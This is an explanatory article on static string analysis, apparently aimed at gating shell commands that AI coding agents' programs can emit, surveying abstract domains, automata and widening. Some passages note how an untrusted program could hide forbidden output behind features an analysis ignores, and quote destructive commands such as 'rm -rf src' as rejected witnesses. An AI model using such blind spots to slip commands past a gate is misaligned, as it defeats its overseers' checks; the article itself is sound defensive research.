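# Static string analysis: checking what a program can emit against a grammar before it runs

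## What is being checked, and what an analysis can promise

Static string analysis computes, without running a program, a set of strings that covers everything the program could produce at a chosen point. Researchers developed it mainly for web programs, which assemble database queries, HTML pages and scripts from pieces of text, and later used related methods on shell scripts. AI coding agents write the same kind of program. For example, an agent tidying a code repository may write a short script that builds a dozen shell commands from file names and runs them. A checker could compute the set of commands the script can issue and let it run only if they all belong to a grammar of permitted commands. Researchers have measured the analysis on ordinary human-written code, but using it to gate agent-written programs is still mostly a proposal.

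### Commands, programs that build commands, and their readers

A finished command is easy to check because a parser can read the whole text and determine whether it fits the grammar. Guards on agents' shell commands usually check finished commands. The guard in *CARE* (2026), for example, unwraps and scores a single command before the agent may execute it.

A program that will build commands has no single text to parse. Take this JavaScript fragment, in which `files` is a list of names that arrives at run time and `run` hands a string to the shell:

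```
let cmd = "git add";
for (const f of files) {
  if (!/^[a-z0-9_-]+$/.test(f)) throw Error();
  cmd += " src/" + f + ".js";
}
run(cmd);
```

The command `git add` makes the version-control tool git include the named files in its next snapshot of the code. For each name, the loop appends a path, or aborts the program if the name contains anything other than lower-case letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. A parser can find the pieces `"git add"`, `" src/"` and `".js"` in the source, but the command exists only after the loop has run. The list of names can have any length, so there are infinitely many possible commands.

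The fragment is a small *generator program*, meaning an untrusted program that builds strings and hands them over. The call to `run` is its *sink*, the point where a built string leaves the program to be executed or sent:

```
run(cmd);          // a sink: the shell will execute the string
history.push(cmd); // not a sink: the string stays in the program
```

Programmers lose track of what such code emits even when nobody is trying to exploit it. *Precise Analysis of String Expressions* (Christensen, Møller and Schwartzbach, 2003) opens with a Java method that appends `WHERE studentid=` to the database query `SELECT * FROM address` without a space between them. The method compiles and works when the student number is zero, but otherwise it sends the database a broken query.

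Malware writers create the same opacity on purpose. *Static Program Analysis for String Manipulation Languages* (Arceri and Mastroeni, 2018) includes a JavaScript sample that assembles an instruction for opening a shell in Internet Explorer from letters in scrambled strings, then passes it to `eval`, which executes a string as code. A text search for the instruction doesn't find it, and the analysers used for comparison in the paper lost all information about what `eval` would receive.

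Analysing the generator program determines which strings it can emit, but whether those strings are harmless depends on the program that receives them. A shell reads the string from `run`, possibly rewrites it, and starts git, which interprets the resulting words in its own way. At other sinks the receiver is a database server or a JavaScript interpreter. Somebody has to put knowledge of how the receiver behaves into the grammar. In the fragment, the paths contain only characters that the shell passes on unchanged. But if an earlier step of the same program had put a different executable called `git` at the front of the search path, a conforming string would run the wrong program, and no grammar over command strings can prevent that.

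### Grammars, languages and automata

An *allowed grammar* is a formal description of the strings that may reach a given sink. For the fragment it is this pattern:

```
git add( src/[a-z0-9_-]+\.js)+
```

Square brackets list permitted characters, `+` means one or more repetitions of what precedes it, and `\.` stands for a literal dot. Two strings to try it on:

```
git add src/app.js src/db-2.js     accepted
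git add src/app.js; rm -rf src     rejected
```

The rejected line would delete the source directory, since the shell treats the semicolon as the start of a new command.

In formal language theory a *language* is simply a set of strings, finite or infinite. A language is *regular* if one can build it from single characters using choice, concatenation and repetition, which is what patterns like the one above do:

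```
pattern:  a+b+
strings:  ab, aab, abb, aaabb, ...
```

The regular languages are exactly the ones that a *finite automaton* can recognise. This is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one character at a time, moves between states as it goes, and accepts if it ends in a designated state. An automaton for the pattern `a+` needs two states and two moves:

```
start --a--> seen
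seen  --a--> seen     (accept if the string ends in "seen")
```

Its only memory is the state it is in, so it cannot count without limit. *Context-free* languages go further, because their rules can nest a construct inside itself:

```
S -> ab
S -> aSb
```

These two rules generate `ab`, `aabb`, `aaabbb` and so on, with equal numbers of a's and b's, and no finite automaton recognises that set. Nested brackets have the same structure, which is why the syntax of most programming languages needs at least a context-free grammar. The allowed grammar for the fragment is regular, which helps because an algorithm can always decide whether one regular language is contained in another, but no algorithm can do this for every pair of context-free languages.

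### Why the exact set is out of reach

With a little care a person can write down exactly which strings the fragment sends to `run`. No tool can do this for every program. Møller and Schwartzbach (2025), in *Static Program Analysis*, give a short proof for numeric variables, and it carries over to commands. Let `simulate(M)` run an arbitrary program M and return true if M ever stops:

```
let cmd = "git add src/app.js";
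if (simulate(M)) cmd = "rm -rf src";
run(cmd);
```

The destructive command reaches the sink if and only if M stops. A tool that computed exact output sets would therefore decide, for any M, whether M stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every question about a program's input and output that doesn't have the same answer for all programs.

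Møller and Schwartzbach show that whether a program can emit a given string remains undecidable even if the checker accepts only programs that always terminate. They cap the simulation at a number of steps that depends on the input. The capped program always finishes, but deciding whether some input makes it emit `rm -rf src` would still solve the halting problem.

The theorem rules out a tool that gives the exact answer every time, but a tool may still be able to check a particular program. It can answer either "yes, definitely" or "maybe". Such a tool could answer "maybe" to everything, so the engineering effort goes into answering "yes" as often as possible.

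### Computing with descriptions

The theory behind such tools is *abstract interpretation*, which Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot formulated in the late 1970s. At each point in a program, a variable has a set of values it can hold across all possible runs. These sets may be infinite, and in general no algorithm can compute them, so the analysis works with finite descriptions of them.

Søndergaard, in *String Abstract Domains and Their Combination*, uses a program that sets a variable to `foo` and then, on some runs, changes it to `zoo`. The exact set at the end is {foo, zoo}. One very cheap description keeps only the characters. Two maps connect the sets with the descriptions:

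- Abstraction, written α, turns a set of strings into a description. Here α({foo, zoo}) = {f, o, z}.
- Concretization, written γ, turns a description back into the set of all strings that fit it. Here γ({f, o, z}) is every string that uses no characters besides f, o and z.

The round trip returns `foo` and `zoo`, and along with them `zoffo` and infinitely many other strings that the program never produces.

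An *abstract domain* is a family of descriptions with rules for comparing and combining them. Descriptions are ordered so that *d* lies below *e*, written *d* ⊑ *e*, when γ(*d*) ⊆ γ(*e*), which means lower descriptions are more specific. Wherever two paths through the program meet, the analysis combines their descriptions by taking the *join*, the lowest description that lies above both. For character sets, the join is union. If one branch yields `foo` and the other `bar`, the join of {f, o} and {a, b, r} is {a, b, f, o, r}, which also covers strings that neither original set covers, such as `fab`.

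The analysis also needs a *transfer function* for each operation in the program, which is a rule for how the operation affects descriptions. Under this domain, concatenating two strings means taking the union of their character sets. The analysis goes through the program much as an interpreter would, except that each variable holds a description instead of a value. With some domains, the descriptions in a loop could keep growing forever, so the analysis has to enlarge them deliberately (*widening*) to make sure it stops.

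In a well-behaved domain the two maps satisfy a pair of conditions, for every set of strings *S* and every description *d*:

*S* ⊆ γ(α(*S*))  and  α(γ(*d*)) ⊑ *d*

The left-hand condition means that describing a set and converting the description back to a set may add strings but never loses any. The right-hand condition ensures that α gives the tightest description available. Such a pair of maps is called a Galois connection.

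Some useful domains have no tightest description for certain sets of strings. Arceri and Mastroeni, for example, describe sets of strings by finite automata, that is, by regular languages. The set `ab`, `aabb`, `aaabbb`, … isn't regular, so any regular language that contains all of it must also contain some string outside it. Removing that string leaves a smaller regular language that still covers the set, so no regular language is the tightest description. This makes little difference in practice, because the guarantee that matters needs only γ.

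Researchers have not settled which descriptions suit strings best. Nepeivoda and Afanasyev (2025) point out in *Abstract String Domain Defined with Word Equations as a Reduced Product* that the well-known domains for numbers all rest on systems of linear equations. String analyses use grammars, automata and logical formulas, and the paper proposes adding equations between strings with unknown parts. For example, Z = X`ab`Y means that Z contains `ab`.

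### What follows from a pass, and from a failure

*C* is the set of strings that reach the sink in some real run, *L* is the *possible-output language* that the analysis computes for that sink, and *G* is the language of the allowed grammar. The analysis is *sound* if *C* ⊆ *L*, so that it never misses a string the program can produce. (For automated testing tools, "sound" is used in the opposite sense, to mean that every reported error is genuine.) The fewer strings *L* contains outside *C*, the more *precise* the analysis is. An analysis that always returns the set of all strings is sound but too imprecise to be useful.

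The *inclusion test* asks whether *L* ⊆ *G*. If it succeeds, the conclusion takes one line:

*C* ⊆ *L* and *L* ⊆ *G*, therefore *C* ⊆ *G*.

An analysis can show that every run of a program conforms to the grammar, including runs on inputs that nobody thought of. Testing can't show this. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* explains that testing considers a subset of the possible executions, so it can miss errors, while abstract interpretation considers a superset, so it can report errors that never occur.

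If *L* is not inside *G*, the grammar rejects at least one string in *L*, called a *witness*. A failed test proves little because the witness may or may not be in *C*.

If an analysis runs the character-set domain on the git fragment, it soundly describes the string at the sink as containing only lower-case letters, digits, underscores, hyphens, dots, slashes and spaces. This description allows `rm -rf /`, the command to delete everything on the machine, so the inclusion test fails with that string as a witness. The program can't produce it, because its output always begins with `git add`. A rejection caused only by strings that the program can't produce is a *false alarm*. This witness alone doesn't show that the rejection is a false alarm, because the description also allows many other strings that the grammar rejects, and the program might produce one of those. The same description is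 enough to prove a weaker policy, that no semicolon, dollar sign or vertical bar ever reaches the shell, because it includes none of those characters.

Now suppose a better analysis finds the exact set, still taking `files` to be a list of strings:

```
git add( src/[a-z0-9_-]+\.js)*
```

The only difference from the allowed grammar is the final `*`, which means zero or more repetitions where the grammar requires at least one. The test fails again, and the one remaining witness is the bare string `git add`, which the program can actually produce. If `files` is empty, the loop body never executes and `run` receives a command with no paths. The consequences are trivial, because git just reports that there is nothing to add, but the program does violate its grammar. The earlier rejection was therefore also correct, because the character-set description covers the bare `git add` too, and dismissing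 `rm -rf /` as impossible would not have cleared the program.

The obvious repair is to add `if (files.length === 0) throw Error();` at the top, so that the bare `git add` can no longer occur. An analysis that models the loop as "zero or more passes", without connecting the number of passes to the length of the list, will still report it, but now the report is a false alarm. Because the only witness is the same string before and after the repair, a person or another tool has to look at the code to tell the real error from the false alarm.

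Better domains reduce false alarms but can't eliminate them. Cousot notes that, because of undecidability, every automatic method of this kind raises them on infinitely many programs. How often they occur on real programs has to be measured, and early results were good. Christensen and colleagues wrote a regular language that covers common database queries, an automaton of 631 states, and used it to check nine small Java programs with 29 sinks between them. Most of the programs came from textbooks and database manuals. Each analysis took less than six seconds on a 2003 desktop machine, and the tool reported two errors, both genuine. One was a serious security hole in a guest-book program. The tool produced the shortest offending query, in which a single quotation mark typed into the e-mail field upsets the quoting of the whole command.

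The sample is only nine small programs, none of them written to evade the checker. The paper also briefly notes that the same test could apply to the arguments of `Runtime.exec`, the Java method that launches external commands, with a permitted subset of shell commands as the grammar. This is essentially the check now proposed for agents' programs, but the paper reports no measurements of it.

Soundness matters more than precision when a program's author is untrusted. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto on the state of program analysis, states that its authors know of no realistic whole-program tool that is sound throughout. Tool builders model most of a language conservatively but deliberately ignore a few features that would make the results useless if modeled the same way. A typical JavaScript analysis, for example, may assume that `eval` does nothing unless it can determine the argument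 in advance. This is reasonable for finding bugs in a colleague's code, but in a gate it breaks the chain at *C* ⊆ *L*, because an author can hide forbidden output behind a feature the analysis ignores. A gate would have to treat such a feature as capable of anything or refuse programs that contain it, and either choice causes false alarms.

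## Cheap descriptions of strings: constants, prefixes, characters and lengths

The character-set domain that failed on the git fragment is one of about a dozen simple string domains. Each keeps one kind of fact about a string and discards the rest, so a description takes little memory and an analysis can combine two of them quickly. On the git fragment, an analysis that uses these domains together can prove that the command starts with `git add` and contains no character that could start a second command, but not that it names only JavaScript files under `src`.

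### Five domains and their rules

In this table, "unknown" is the description that covers every string.

| Domain | Description | Join | Concatenation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | one string, or unknown | the string if both sides agree, otherwise unknown | the two strings end to end; unknown if either is unknown |
| String set with bound *k* | at most *k* strings, or unknown | union; unknown if it exceeds *k* | every left string followed by every right string, with the same limit |
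| Length interval | [*lo*, *hi*] | [min(*lo*, *lo*′), max(*hi*, *hi*′)] | [*lo* + *lo*′, *hi* + *hi*′] |
| Character inclusion | [*L*, *U*]: characters that must occur, characters that may occur | [*L* ∩ *L*′, *U* ∪ *U*′] | [*L* ∪ *L*′, *U* ∪ *U*′] |
| Prefix-suffix | ⟨*p*, *s*⟩: the string starts with *p* and ends with *s* | longest common prefix of *p* and *p*′, longest common suffix of *s* and *s*′ | ⟨*p*, *s*′⟩ |

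Every domain also needs a description of the empty set, for code that can never run. For the set {foo, zoo}, Søndergaard gives the length interval [3, 3], the character description [{o}, {f, o, z}] and the pair ⟨ε, oo⟩, where ε is the empty string. A string set with *k* = 2 holds both strings exactly, but the constant domain returns only "unknown".

In the git fragment, `cmd` is the constant `git add` before the loop. After one pass it contains a file name known only at run time, so the constant and string-set domains represent it as "unknown" from then on. String sets help when a program chooses between a few literals, as in `c ? "add" : "rm"`.

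Lengths do slightly better. Each pass adds at least nine characters: five for ` src/`, three for `.js` and at least one for the name. The description after one pass is [16, ∞], and joining it with the [7, 7] from before the loop gives [7, ∞]. That still admits `rm -rf /`, which has eight characters. If every name had exactly one character, the upper bound would rise by nine on each pass without limit, so this domain needs either widening or a cap.

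Character inclusion adds a set of required characters, *L*, to the one-sided version from the git example. Here *L* contains the space and the letters a, d, g, i and t, all from `git add`, and *U* is the same set of permitted characters as before. The required characters rule out `rm -rf /`, which has no g, but not `rm -rf digital`, which contains all six. *U* excludes semicolons and dollar signs only if the analysis has a transfer function for the test `/^[a-z0-9_-]+$/`. An analysis that ignores the test must allow any character in the file name.

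The prefix-suffix domain starts from ⟨`git add`, `git add`⟩ and reaches ⟨`git add`, `.js`⟩ after one pass. The join keeps the prefix and loses the suffix, because `git add` and `.js` have no common ending. The result, "starts with `git add`", excludes both `rm` commands. *Twinning automata and regular expressions for string static analysis* (2020) includes a similar test program, which starts from `Repeat: ` and appends user input and an exclamation mark in a loop. The prefix domain again keeps `Repeat: ` throughout, and the suffix domain loses everything.

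The prefix-suffix domain has a weakness that matters for ordinary code. It can't hold a single string: ⟨foo, foo⟩ covers `foo`, but also `foofoo` and `foo-bar-foo`. Its concatenation rule must therefore allow for unseen text after the known prefix, and `git` followed by ` add` yields only the prefix `git`. The empty string is worse, because its description ⟨ε, ε⟩ covers every string. Many programs build commands like this:

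```
let cmd = "";
cmd += "git add";
```

After the second line, the domain has the suffix `git add` and no prefix. Running the constant domain alongside it avoids the problem, because that domain holds both pieces exactly.

Character inclusion loses nothing at a concatenation, because the characters of the combined string are exactly those of its parts. The general term for this is completeness. A domain is *complete* for an operation *f* if describing the exact result gives the same answer as applying the transfer function *f*♯ to the described inputs:

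α(*f*(*S*)) = *f*♯(α(*S*))

In *Completeness of String Analysis for Dynamic Languages* (2021), Arceri, Olliaro and colleagues apply a general construction that repairs an incomplete domain by adding as few descriptions as possible. They illustrate it with the signs of numbers. The signs of two numbers determine the sign of their product but not always the sign of their sum. Repairing the sign domain for addition turns it into the domain of intervals. The construction isn't a general algorithm, because it may never finish on infinite domains.

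### Combining the facts

The simplest combination is the *direct product*. The analysis runs several domains side by side, and a combined description covers the strings that fit all of its components. For the git fragment, the product of prefix-suffix, character inclusion and length describes this set:

```
git add[a-z0-9_./ -]*
```

This is a much better result than any of the domains gives alone. It proves that the shell will run one git command and nothing after it, so the program would satisfy a policy that required only that.

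The allowed grammar requires more, and the product still admits `git add --all`, which puts every changed file in the repository into the next snapshot. The program can't produce that command, because it always writes ` src/` before a file name. But ` src/` falls in the middle of the string, where none of the domains records the order of characters, so the inclusion test fails. It would still fail if the program were repaired to stop when the list of files is empty.

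A direct product can also lose information that its components jointly hold. Søndergaard compares two descriptions built from lengths and characters:

- length [3, 3], with a, b and c required and nothing else permitted;
- length [0, 3], with a, b and c required and d also permitted.

Both descriptions cover exactly the six arrangements of `abc`, since the three required characters fill all three places and leave no room for a `d`. Later operations that look at one component at a time will lose precision if they use the looser description. A *reduced product* treats all descriptions with the same meaning as one and uses the tightest.

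Combining these domains so that each tightens the others is easy to define but hard to implement. One approach is to write translators that use one domain's information to tighten another's. For example, a set of required characters puts a lower bound on the length. With *n* domains there are *n*(*n* − 1) such translators, so five domains need twenty, and even a full set can miss a contradiction. Søndergaard takes an alphabet of a, b, c and d and imposes three conditions: the string has five or six characters, it uses all four letters, and it starts with `ab` and ends with `aba`. Any two of these are compatible, so no translator from one domain to another changes anything. But no string meets all three, because the c and the d must both fit between the prefix and the suffix, which takes at least seven characters.

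Nepeivoda and Afanasyev point out two further problems with reductions. Applying a reduction repeatedly may never reach a stable result, and the reduced descriptions may no longer form a lattice, so the order in which an analysis joins three of them can affect the outcome. Their own domain combines a constant, a prefix, a suffix and a set of known substrings. If one component is impossible, the reduction marks the whole description as impossible. If the constant is known, the reduction checks it against the other components and then copies it into them. It also adds the prefix and suffix to the known substrings if they aren't already covered.

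Amadini, Søndergaard and colleagues proposed avoiding the translators by using a more expressive *reference domain* as a common language. Regular languages work well for strings because a finite automaton can express every fact in the table. The analysis converts each component to an automaton, intersects the automata, and derives more precise components from the result. Each domain needs only translations to and from the reference domain, so adding another doesn't require changes to the existing ones.

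Søndergaard works through a case with the alphabet a, b and c. The prefix is `ab`, the suffix is `ba`, both a and b must occur, the length is at most three, and the constant is unknown. The intersection accepts only `aba`, so the constant changes from unknown to `aba`.

A second example uses a loop that starts with `aaa` and adds an `a` whenever the string is shorter than four characters. By exchanging information through regular languages, the simple domains establish that the value at the top of the loop is always `aaa` or `aaaa`. Several analyses that use automata directly, and enlarge them so that the analysis of the loop terminates, return an infinite set. The simple domains are more precise here because the length component captures the test in the loop.

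The same procedure doesn't improve the result for the git fragment. The intersection of the three automata is the pattern already shown, which matches `git add --all`. A reference domain can recover what the components imply together, but not a fact that all of them discarded.

### Bricks and wildcards

To exclude `git add --all`, a description has to record some of the order of characters in the middle of the string. Researchers have tried several formats that do this but cannot express every regular language.

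A *brick* is a finite set of strings with a minimum and maximum number of repetitions, and a description is a sequence of bricks. The brick [{ab, c}]¹,² means one or two pieces, each either `ab` or `c`, so it covers `ab`, `c`, `abab`, `abc`, `cab` and `cc`. If the git program took its names from a fixed list of two files and added between one and five of them, two bricks would describe its output exactly:

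[{`git add`}]¹,¹ [{` src/app.js`, ` src/db-2.js`}]¹,⁵

The actual fragment accepts infinitely many names, so no finite set of strings can hold them all. *Dashed strings*, a variant that repeats characters instead of strings, can describe one path as fixed text, a run of permitted characters and `.js`, but they can't repeat the whole path. The allowed grammar has one repetition inside another, which neither format can express.

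Park, Im and Ryu, in *Precise and Scalable Static Analysis of jQuery using a Regular Expression Domain*, took a different route in 2016. Their simple regular expressions consist of literal characters and a wildcard that stands for any string, and a description can hold several such expressions. With `…` as the wildcard, the git fragment fits this pair:

```
git add
git add src/….js
```

Neither expression matches `git add --all`. But the wildcard in the second one covers every character, so that expression also matches `git add src/x; rm -rf src/y.js`. Intersecting it with the character-inclusion result excludes strings with a semicolon but still allows `git add src/x --all y.js`, so false witnesses remain, though they are more contrived.

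Because the format is restricted, Park and colleagues can give rules for deciding in polynomial time whether one expression's language is contained in another's, and they prove that the rules are exact. They added the domain to SAFE, an open-source JavaScript analyser, and found that it improved precision and scalability on programs that use jQuery, a widely used JavaScript library. The leading analysers had previously failed on even simple jQuery programs.

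### The domains inside TAJS, JSAI and SAFE

Analysers for whole JavaScript programs track strings mostly to determine which object properties the code uses. JavaScript code often computes a property's name at run time, and an analysis that loses the name must assume the code could touch any property. The research analysers TAJS, JSAI and SAFE therefore keep a small number of exact strings and a few broader classes of property name. The classes separate numeric strings from other strings because array positions are properties with names like `0` and `1`.

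Søndergaard's test case is the set {foo, NaN}. JavaScript produces the string `NaN` when it converts the value "not a number" to text, and both SAFE and JSAI classify the string as numeric.

| Analyser | Exact strings | Classes | Description of {foo, NaN} | What that description excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | up to *k*, by default one | number; not a number | unknown | nothing |
| JSAI | one | numeric; special; other; also "not special" and "not a number" | not special | built-in names such as `toString` |
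| TAJS | one | unsigned integer; everything else | not an unsigned integer | 0 to 4294967295 |

In *JSAI*, Kashyap, Dewey and colleagues (2014) started with a domain that tracked constants and separated numeric strings from all others. They found that a single lookup with an unknown name returned every built-in method the object inherits, which introduced many impossible values into the rest of the analysis. A domain that could exclude arbitrary sets of strings would have taken a lot of computation, so they put the built-in names in a separate "special" class.

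The classes of two strings don't always determine the class of their concatenation. `4` followed by `2` is a number but `4.2` followed by `7.1` isn't, and the non-numbers `N` and `aN` combine into `NaN`, which counts as a number. The classes are also nearly useless for commands. At most, any of the three analyses can establish that the string in the git fragment isn't a number, and JSAI can also establish that it isn't a built-in name.

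### Experiments on JavaScript

In *String Analysis for Dynamic Field Access* (2014), Madsen and Andreasen studied how much precision an analyser can get with very little computation. They described twelve domains, seven of them new, and concentrated on those that can compare, join and concatenate descriptions in constant time. Their prefix-suffix domain keeps only the first and last character. Their character-inclusion domain packs each of its two sets into a 64-bit word and ignores case. The semicolon and the dollar sign have their own bits, but the vertical bar and the backtick, which also matter to a shell, share one bit with the empty string and all other characters that lack their own.

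One of the new domains adds up a string's character codes and keeps the remainder after division by 64. It can show that `foo`, with remainder 4, differs from `The`, `quick`, `brown` and `fox`, whose remainders are 33, 29, 40 and 13. This works well for telling a few property names apart, but it is useless for commands because different strings can share a remainder, as `git add` and `fox` do.

Madsen and Andreasen tested the domains on recordings of real runs. Twelve popular websites, modified to use instrumented copies of common JavaScript libraries, produced about 80,000 accesses with computed property names. For each place in the source, they described all the names observed there and checked whether the description also matched other properties of the object. The table shows the percentage of places with no such false match. For the last two columns, they used only the roughly 8,000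 accesses whose names came from concatenation, and described the pieces before joining them. "Own" refers to the object's own properties and "inherited" to those it gets from its prototypes.

| Domain | All accesses, own | All accesses, inherited | With concatenation, own | With concatenation, inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% | 31% | 21% | 14% |
| Character inclusion | 79% | 78% | 64% | 93% |
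| Hybrid | 89% | 86% | 90% | 97% |

The hybrid is the product of character inclusion, sets of up to three strings and the remainder domain. These figures are upper limits for each domain on those runs, because a static analysis must also work out which strings can reach each place. Madsen and Andreasen also built the hybrid into a static analyser and compared it with constants on ten programs. The analyser ran more than 1.5 times as fast with the hybrid on seven of them, and on one the time fell from 5.9 seconds to 0.3. A more precise string domain can speed up the analysis because the analyser spends less time following impossible values.

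Amadini, Søndergaard and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2017. They extended SAFE so that users could combine about a dozen domains, and tested the domains on 72 programs: 61 from a jQuery tutorial and 11 from JSAI's test set, mostly browser add-ons. They scored each domain by counting the places where the analysis couldn't narrow the possibilities to one object, one function or a finite set of property names. The tool stopped if the imprecision became too great, for example when a call had more than twenty possible targets.

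A product of three domains (character inclusion, SAFE's number classes and sets of up to three strings) did as well as the product of all the domains in the study. Allowing sets of up to 128 strings did not help. The domains from TAJS, JSAI and SAFE worked well on JSAI's programs but poorly on jQuery, apparently because they lose all information about the result when a program concatenates an unknown string. Even the best product failed on about 44% of the programs.

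Prefix-suffix did surprisingly badly in this study, but this may not carry over to commands. The start of a command determines which program runs, whereas a property name has no comparable structure. The task in both experiments was also easier than checking commands before they run, because telling a property name from a few dozen others takes much less information than showing that a whole command fits a grammar.

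Later work has mostly made lightweight domains easier to build and combine. *Synthesizing Abstract Transformers* (2021) presents Amurth, a tool that generates transfer functions automatically, and applies it to five of the domains from the extended SAFE. *Whole-value analysis by abstract interpretation* (2026) handles operations that mix strings and numbers, such as taking the characters from position 2 to position 7. Its domains exchange facts, such as a known prefix or a minimum length, in a common format, so a developer can replace one domain without rewriting the others.

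The 2026 study tried this on four small Go programs, including the `Repeat: ` loop, with five string domains and two number domains. On every assertion, each combination gave the same result as a version with hand-written connections, so precision did not improve. The code was about the same length. The gains are convenience and soundness proofs that still hold when the domain changes.

*TARSIS* (Negrini, Arceri and colleagues, 2024) reports, much as the earlier experiments did, that the simple domains run in reasonable time but become very imprecise when a program manipulates strings in more elaborate ways. It proposes instead a version of the automaton domain designed to run faster.

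## Automata as string values, and how loops are made to end

The git fragment repeats ` src/`, a restricted name and `.js` any number of times. None of the simpler formats can express one repetition inside another, but a finite automaton can. An analysis that stores string values as automata can compute the fragment's output exactly if it generalises correctly from the first passes of the loop. With a slightly different setting, it also allows `git add git add`.

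### Regular languages as descriptions

Arceri, Mastroeni and Xu (2020), in *Static Analysis for ECMAScript String Manipulation Programs*, set out this domain for a small language modelled on JavaScript. A description is a regular language over an alphabet of characters, Σ. One description lies below another if the other contains it. The join of two descriptions is their union, and the *meet* is their intersection. The lowest description is the empty language and the highest is Σ*, the set of all strings.

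The union of two regular languages is regular, so this join adds no strings. The set {foo, zoo} stays as it is, as does any other finite set.

Different automata can recognise the same language, so the analysis converts each one to a standard form. It makes the automaton *deterministic*, which means that each state has at most one move for each character, and then removes redundant states. Every regular language has exactly one minimal deterministic automaton, apart from the names of the states, so the analysis can check whether two automata recognise the same language by comparing their minimal forms.

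### String operations on automata

To concatenate two values, the analysis connects every accepting state of the first automaton to the start of the second, then restores the standard form. The resulting automaton accepts exactly the strings that consist of a string from the first language followed by one from the second.

This is exact for two unrelated values, but the domain describes each variable separately. Suppose a program makes a backup copy:

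```
run("cp " + f + " " + f + ".bak");
```

Both occurrences of `f` hold the same name in any real run. The analysis uses the language of `f` twice without requiring the two names to match, so it also allows `cp a b.bak`. An automaton could reject this command by tracking the first character of the name, but it would still allow others, such as `cp ab ac.bak`. If `f` can be any name, no finite automaton accepts exactly the commands the program can produce, because no fixed number of states is enough to check that two strings of unbounded length are equal.

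For a substring from position *i* up to but not including position *j*, let *S*ᵢ be the set of strings left over after removing the first *i* characters. Let *X*/*Y* be the set of strings that become members of *X* when some string from *Y* follows them. The rule for *i* ≤ *j* is then:

(*S*ᵢ/*S*ⱼ ∩ Σ^(*j*−*i*)) ∪ (*S*ᵢ ∩ Σ^(<*j*−*i*))

The left part of the rule selects substrings of the full length, *j* − *i*, and the right part adds the shorter pieces of strings that end before position *j*. Applied to positions 1 to 3 of the language that contains `hello`, `bc` and every run of a's, the rule gives `el`, `c`, `aa`, `a` and the empty string. If the analysis can't determine either position, the result is every substring of every string in the language. An earlier version by Arceri and Mastroeni accepts ranges of positions, which avoids some of this loss of precision. For {lang, hello}, a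 start at 1 and an end at 3 or later, it returns exactly `an`, `ang`, `el`, `ell` and `ello`.

*Twinning automata and regular expressions for string static analysis* gives a rule for a `replace` operation that changes every occurrence of a search text. If the search text is a single known string, the analysis substitutes the new text wherever the old one occurs along a path through the automaton. If the search text could be either `bbb` or `cc`, the analysis keeps the old text as an alternative to the new, because the program might be searching for the other string. If the value contains a loop, the rule returns "any string", so a single call that changed `src` to `lib` after the git loop would discard everything the analysis had established about the command. This is a weakness of the rule, since standard constructions can replace a fixed string throughout a regular language exactly.

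A branch on a regular-expression test lets the analysis describe a value more precisely. In the git fragment, `f` comes from outside the program, so its description starts as Σ*. Only names that pass the test `/^[a-z0-9_-]+$/` reach the concatenation, so the analysis intersects Σ* with the pattern and obtains `[a-z0-9_-]+`. On the failing branch, it intersects the value with the complement, the set of strings that don't match. The language studied by Arceri and colleagues has no regular-expression tests, but the intersection they define is enough to handle the passing branch. This domain is also closed under complement, which Søndergaard points out is true of very few abstract domains.

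The analysis has to translate the pattern carefully. Without the anchors `^` and `$`, the test passes any string that contains at least one permitted character, including `x; rm -rf src`. In Python, `$` also matches just before a final newline, and a newline ends a shell command. Patterns that refer back to text they matched earlier can describe languages that aren't regular. For these, the analysis may use a larger regular language on the passing branch, but not that language's complement on the failing branch, because the complement would leave out strings that fail.

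### Why the loop never settles

An analysis of a loop repeatedly runs the transfer functions over the body and joins the result with the value from before. It stops when a pass adds nothing. Writing N for `[a-z0-9_-]+`, these are the values of `cmd` at the top of the git loop:

```
before the loop:  git add                           8 states
after one pass:   git add( src/N\.js)?             17 states
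after two:        git add( src/N\.js){0,2}         26 states
```

The question mark means zero or one repetition, and `{0,2}` means up to two. Each pass adds another path and nine more states, so the sequence never ends.

A *widening operator*, written ∇, replaces the join in such a loop. Its result must cover both inputs, and repeated use must produce a sequence that stops changing after finitely many steps. For automata, the usual method is to merge states. A merged state keeps all the moves of the states it replaces, so the automaton still accepts every string it accepted before. Merging can also create new paths. If one of the merged states comes after the other, the path between them becomes a loop that the automaton can follow any number of times.

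Merging all the states into one would guarantee that the analysis ends, but the resulting automaton would accept any sequence of the characters on its transitions, which is roughly what the character-set domain gives. The difficulty is choosing which states to merge.

*Widening for Automata* (D'silva, 2006) compares this choice with learning a language from examples. The analysis must infer a pattern from the strings produced in the first few passes. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can do this reliably from positive examples alone if the candidates include every finite language and at least one infinite one. Program analysis is easier because inferring too large a language makes the result less precise but still sound.

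### Three rules for merging

Bartzis and Bultan, in *Widening Arithmetic Automata*, designed an early operator for sets of integers, which they wrote in binary and stored as automata. It compares the old automaton with the new one. An old state corresponds to a new state in either of two cases:

- the same strings lead from both to acceptance;
- some string leads from the start of each automaton to that state, and neither is a dead state, from which nothing is accepted.

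States of the new automaton merge if they correspond to the same state of the old one. For a counter that starts at zero and grows by a constant on each step, this merging gives exactly the multiples of that constant.

The operator doesn't guarantee the analysis ends. Dropping the exception for dead states would guarantee it, because the result would never have more states than the smaller input and there are only finitely many automata of a given size. But Bartzis and Bultan found that this version was usually too coarse to prove anything, so they left it out of their implementation.

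D'silva studied several operators in a common framework. One was the *k-tails* rule, which Biermann and Feldman introduced in 1972 for inferring machines from examples. Under this rule, two states correspond if the same strings of length at most k lead from them to acceptance. A larger k distinguishes more states and gives a more precise result.

Whether k-tails terminates depends on what the analysis compares. If it compares each new automaton with itself, termination is certain, because there are only finitely many sets of strings of length up to k and any two states with the same set merge. For an alphabet of *p* ≥ 2 characters, D’silva bounds the number of steps by

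2^((*p*^(*k*+1) − 1)/(*p* − 1))

With two characters and k = 1, the bound is 8. With 26 letters and k = 7, the exponent alone exceeds eight billion, so the bound is too large to help in setting a time limit. If the analysis always compares with the first automaton in the sequence, it may never stop.

Arceri and colleagues use k-tails but take the join first:

*A* ∇ₖ *A*′ = the automaton for *A* ⊔ *A*′, after merging those of its states that correspond to the same state of *A*

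The termination guarantee comes from D'silva's work and depends on how the automata are compared. A cautious implementer could therefore switch to comparing the automaton with itself after a fixed number of passes. This is always sound because merging states never loses a string.

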